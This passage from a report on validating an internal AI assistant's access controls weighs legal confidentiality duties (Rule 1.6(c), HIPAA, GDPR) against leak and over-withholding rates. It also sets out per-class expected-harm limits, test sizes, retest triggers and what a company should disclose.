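Roitblat's argument about relevance does not justify leaks, even where it is correct. Extra copies make up for low recall because a requesting party needs only one document containing a fact, but a company keeping that fact secret has to protect every copy. The next table shows what happens when five documents contain the same fact and the screen handles each independently. The assistant's figures are for one restricted-source query about each document.

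| Recall for each document | Chance that the requesting party gets the fact | Chance that the assistant leaks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 97% | 97% |
| **80%** | 99.97% | 67% |
| **97%** | Nearly 100% | 14% |

When several documents contain the same fact, a requesting party almost certainly learns it at 80% recall, but an assistant with the same recall would probably leak it. Copies make a leak harmless only if the user is allowed to open one of them, and then the answer was not a leak, because the user was entitled to the fact.

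### Other duties to protect information

Lawyers, health organisations and companies that hold personal data have duties to protect information, and these duties could also provide a standard. They are closer to an assistant's task than privilege law is, because they last as long as the organisation holds the information.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6(c) covers lawyers, and Minnesota has adopted the same wording in its *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes). The US HIPAA Security Rule, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2003), covers electronic health records held by health providers, insurers and their contractors. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data more broadly, including pay, and sets its security standard in *Article 32 Security of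 processing*.

| | Standard | Factors to weigh | Permitted leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule 1.6(c)** | "Reasonable efforts" to prevent disclosure | Sensitivity, likelihood of disclosure without more safeguards, their cost and difficulty, and their effect on the lawyer's work | None stated |
| **HIPAA Security Rule** | Risks reduced to a "reasonable and appropriate level" | The organisation's size, capabilities and technology, the cost of safeguards, and how probable and serious the risks are | None stated |
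| **GDPR Article 32** | Security "appropriate to the risk" | Available technology, cost, the nature and purpose of the data processing, and how likely and severe the risks to people are | None stated |

None of the three gives a number, but each has details that matter for an assistant. Under the official comment to Rule 1.6(c), a disclosure does not violate the duty if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. The comment lists making software "excessively difficult to use" as a possible drawback of safeguards, so over-withholding matters as well as leaks. Lawyers in the same firm may normally share a client's information unless the client has told the firm to confine it to particular lawyers. A law firm's assistant would have to follow that instruction even when the firm's folders are open to everyone.

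The HIPAA rule is stricter about access, requiring technical safeguards that allow it only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights. A hospital would find it hard to argue that a filter designed to admit 3% of unauthorised requests meets that requirement. The rule also protects availability, meaning that authorised people can use the data when they need it, so a hospital can't comply by having its assistant refuse everything.

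The current text will probably remain in force for some time. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the US health department has moved the expected date of its final amendments from May 2026 to July 2027.

Under the GDPR, a leak alone doesn't prove that an organisation's protections were inappropriate. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in December 2023, in a case where criminals had attacked a Bulgarian public agency and published people's personal data. It held that judges have to examine the protections, and that the organisation has to prove they were appropriate. According to a summary by ICLR, a publisher of law reports, the court reasoned that it would make no sense to let an organisation show that its measures were appropriate if it had to prevent every breach.

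Judge Grimm likewise expected Creative Pipe to show that its privilege search was adequate. In both settings, an organisation that kept no record of its tests would have a weak defence. But the Bulgarian case concerned an outside attack, and a court might be less forgiving of a company whose own assistant disclosed the data to an employee.

### A limit based on expected harm

All three duties weigh how likely a disclosure is, how serious it would be, and what it would cost to prevent. A company can do something similar with numbers. It sorts restricted material into severity classes, estimates the harm from one leak in each class, and calculates:

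expected harm = sum over classes of (queries × leak rate × cost per leak)

It can then turn the formula round to set a limit for each class:

highest acceptable leak rate = tolerated harm ÷ (queries × cost per leak)

No court or regulator has endorsed this method for assistants. It adapts ordinary risk analysis, and its results are only as reliable as the cost estimates used.

Those costs must include harm to the people whose information leaks, even if they never sue or complain. Article 32 refers to risks to the "rights and freedoms of natural persons", not to the company's profits. The head of personnel could propose a cost for a leaked salary, but staff representatives should have a say too, because the staff would suffer the harm.

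An average can also hide unfairness. If an assistant saves 5,000 people a few minutes each and reveals one person's diagnosis, the total benefit may exceed the total harm, but that person bears the harm for everyone else's convenience. This is a good reason to set a separate test for the most serious class of leaks instead of weighing them against the benefits.

### The example company's 120 leaks

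Of the example company's 120 monthly leaks, 20 involve pay or health records. Suppose another 30 reveal contract terms or supplier prices, and the remaining 70 reveal minor matters such as project names. The costs in the next table are invented.

| Class | Leaks a month | Leak rate | Cost per leak | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grave: pay and health records** | 20 | 0.010% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
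| **Serious: contract terms and prices** | 30 | 0.015% | $500 | $15,000 |
| **Mild: project names and similar details** | 70 | 0.035% | $20 | $1,400 |
| **Total** | 120 | 0.060% | | $116,400 |

The grave leaks are a sixth of the total but cause 86% of the harm. If the company stopped every mild leak and no others, its leak rate would fall by more than half, but the harm would fall by only about 1%. A single limit on the overall leak rate would therefore reward the company for stopping mild leaks even if the grave ones continued.

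The assistant also over-withholds 1,960 times a month. If each case wastes about $10 of someone's time, that costs $19,600 a month, far more than all the mild leaks together. The company should therefore be careful about tightening controls on mild material. A stricter setting that halved the mild leaks but increased over-withholding by a tenth would prevent $700 of harm and waste $1,960 of time.

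For pay and health records, the same calculation favours caution. Halving the grave leaks would prevent $50,000 of harm, enough to justify up to 5,000 more wrongly refused or trimmed answers a month. But 5,000 more would over triple the present number, so the company would still want to find a better way. Over-withholding can also cost much more than ten dollars, for example if a payroll clerk can't get the figures on payday. Fu and colleagues found that more useful agents often committed more privacy violations, so the company should measure both leaks and over-withholding before it changes a setting.

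The costs are easy to get wrong. If a grave leak cost $500 instead of $5,000, grave leaks would account for $10,000 a month and serious leaks would become the largest source of harm. The company should repeat the calculation with higher and lower costs, and be wary of any decision that depends on one particular cost estimate.

It could then set a different kind of limit for each class.

In the mild case, the company decides to tolerate $2,000 of harm a month, which allows 100 leaks, or 0.05% of queries. With 70 leaks, the assistant is within the limit. An estimate from the ordinary log sample is good enough, because a small error in it would matter little.

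For serious leaks, the company tolerates $5,000 a month, which allows ten leaks, or 0.005% of queries. The assistant has three times that many. Since these leaks matter more, the company should require the upper confidence limit, not just the estimate, to be below the target. Proving a rate this low from the log would take about 60,000 answers without a leak, but scripted queries need far fewer. If 900 queries a month concern serious material, ten leaks are a miss rate of 1.1%, and about 270 scripted queries without a leak would show that the assistant is below it.

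For grave leaks, the company sets no acceptable number and requires a test that finds none. If 300 scripted queries, each about a different pay or health record, produced no leaks, that would put the miss rate below 1%. With 100 such queries a month in ordinary use, a rate just below 1% would still allow about one leak a month. To show fewer than one leak a year, the company would need about 3,600 test queries without a leak.

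The present assistant misses 20% of grave queries, so it would pass a test of even 20 such queries only about 1% of the time. It should not have access to pay and health records until the company knows why it misses them. Removing those files from its index would be a quick fix, and the personnel department could keep answering questions about them.

Passing the test would not make later leaks acceptable. The 1% limit describes what the test can rule out, and the company should still investigate every grave leak it learns of. It should also fix known defects, even when the leak rate is within the limit. For example, 70 mild leaks is within the limit, but if five of them come from one wrong access list that takes ten minutes to correct, the company should correct it.

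### When to test again

Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a validation result applies to a particular model configuration and a defined set of documents. They recommend considering a new test if the instructions or the model change, or if the documents change substantially. The HIPAA rule similarly requires a fresh evaluation after changes in an organisation's operations or environment that affect security. For an assistant, three kinds of change should lead to a new test:

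- **A new model or new instructions.** The model may become more willing to repeat what it has been given, or better at working around a vague rule. The company should rerun its scripted queries, and also recheck its AI judge, which may miss leaks that the new model words differently.
- **A changed index.** If the company adds an email archive or the files of a business it has bought, it should test queries about the new material first. An improved search engine calls for a full retest even if the files are the same, because an assistant that used to miss restricted documents may now find them.
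- **A changed permission scheme.** A reorganisation can give hundreds of people new roles overnight. The company should compare the new access lists with what the files' owners intended, then run queries from accounts copied from real employees.

Some assistants index new files every day, and nobody can repeat a full audit that often. The company could run a short fixed list of queries automatically each night, and do a full audit every quarter and after any large change. It should decide beforehand what counts as large, such as a 10% increase in files. A company that buys its assistant may not know when the vendor updates the model, so its contract should require notice of updates.

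A grave leak should also lead to a new test, even if nothing has changed, because it may be the first visible sign of a fault that affects many files. One email that Felman's opponents attached to a court filing turned out to be such a sign.

Ahmadia and colleagues advise repeating the validation on the affected documents after a failed test, rather than assuming the repair worked. They also suggest leaving room to revise a numerical target if reaching it would cost too much. Such a revision is reasonable in a lawsuit, where the opposing party can object. A company that relaxes its own limit after failing a test faces no such check, so it should have to get the file owners' agreement and explain the change in its next report.

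### What to disclose

The company should write down its limits and its method before testing. Ahmadia and colleagues say one page can be enough for a simple review. They also list what a party should record afterwards, including how it chose the sample, who reviewed it, the raw counts, the estimates with their intervals, and any repairs and retests.

For an assistant, the report also needs:

- the definition of a leak, including how it treats overshared files and inferences
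- the period covered, the version of the assistant, and any queries missing from the log
- leaks and limits for each severity class, with the assumed cost of a leak
- the over-withholding rate
- the error rates of the reviewers and any AI judge
- every test the assistant failed, not only the one it passed

For the log sample, the company could write: "We estimate that there were 110 leaks last month and are 95% confident that there were no more than 398. Reviewers read 4,000 of 194,160 released answers and found 22 leaks." This is less reassuring than "a leak rate of 0.055%", but it shows readers how uncertain the estimate is.

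Ahmadia and colleagues distinguish between a party's methods and overall results, which it can usually disclose, and its lawyers' private analysis, which it may want to protect. A company has a different reason to withhold some details. A public list of files with faulty permissions would tell curious employees where to look, and publishing an example of a leaked salary would leak it again. The company can give those details to the files' owners and publish the totals. It should share the totals with employees whose pay and health records are in the index, since they bear much of the risk and had no part in choosing the assistant.
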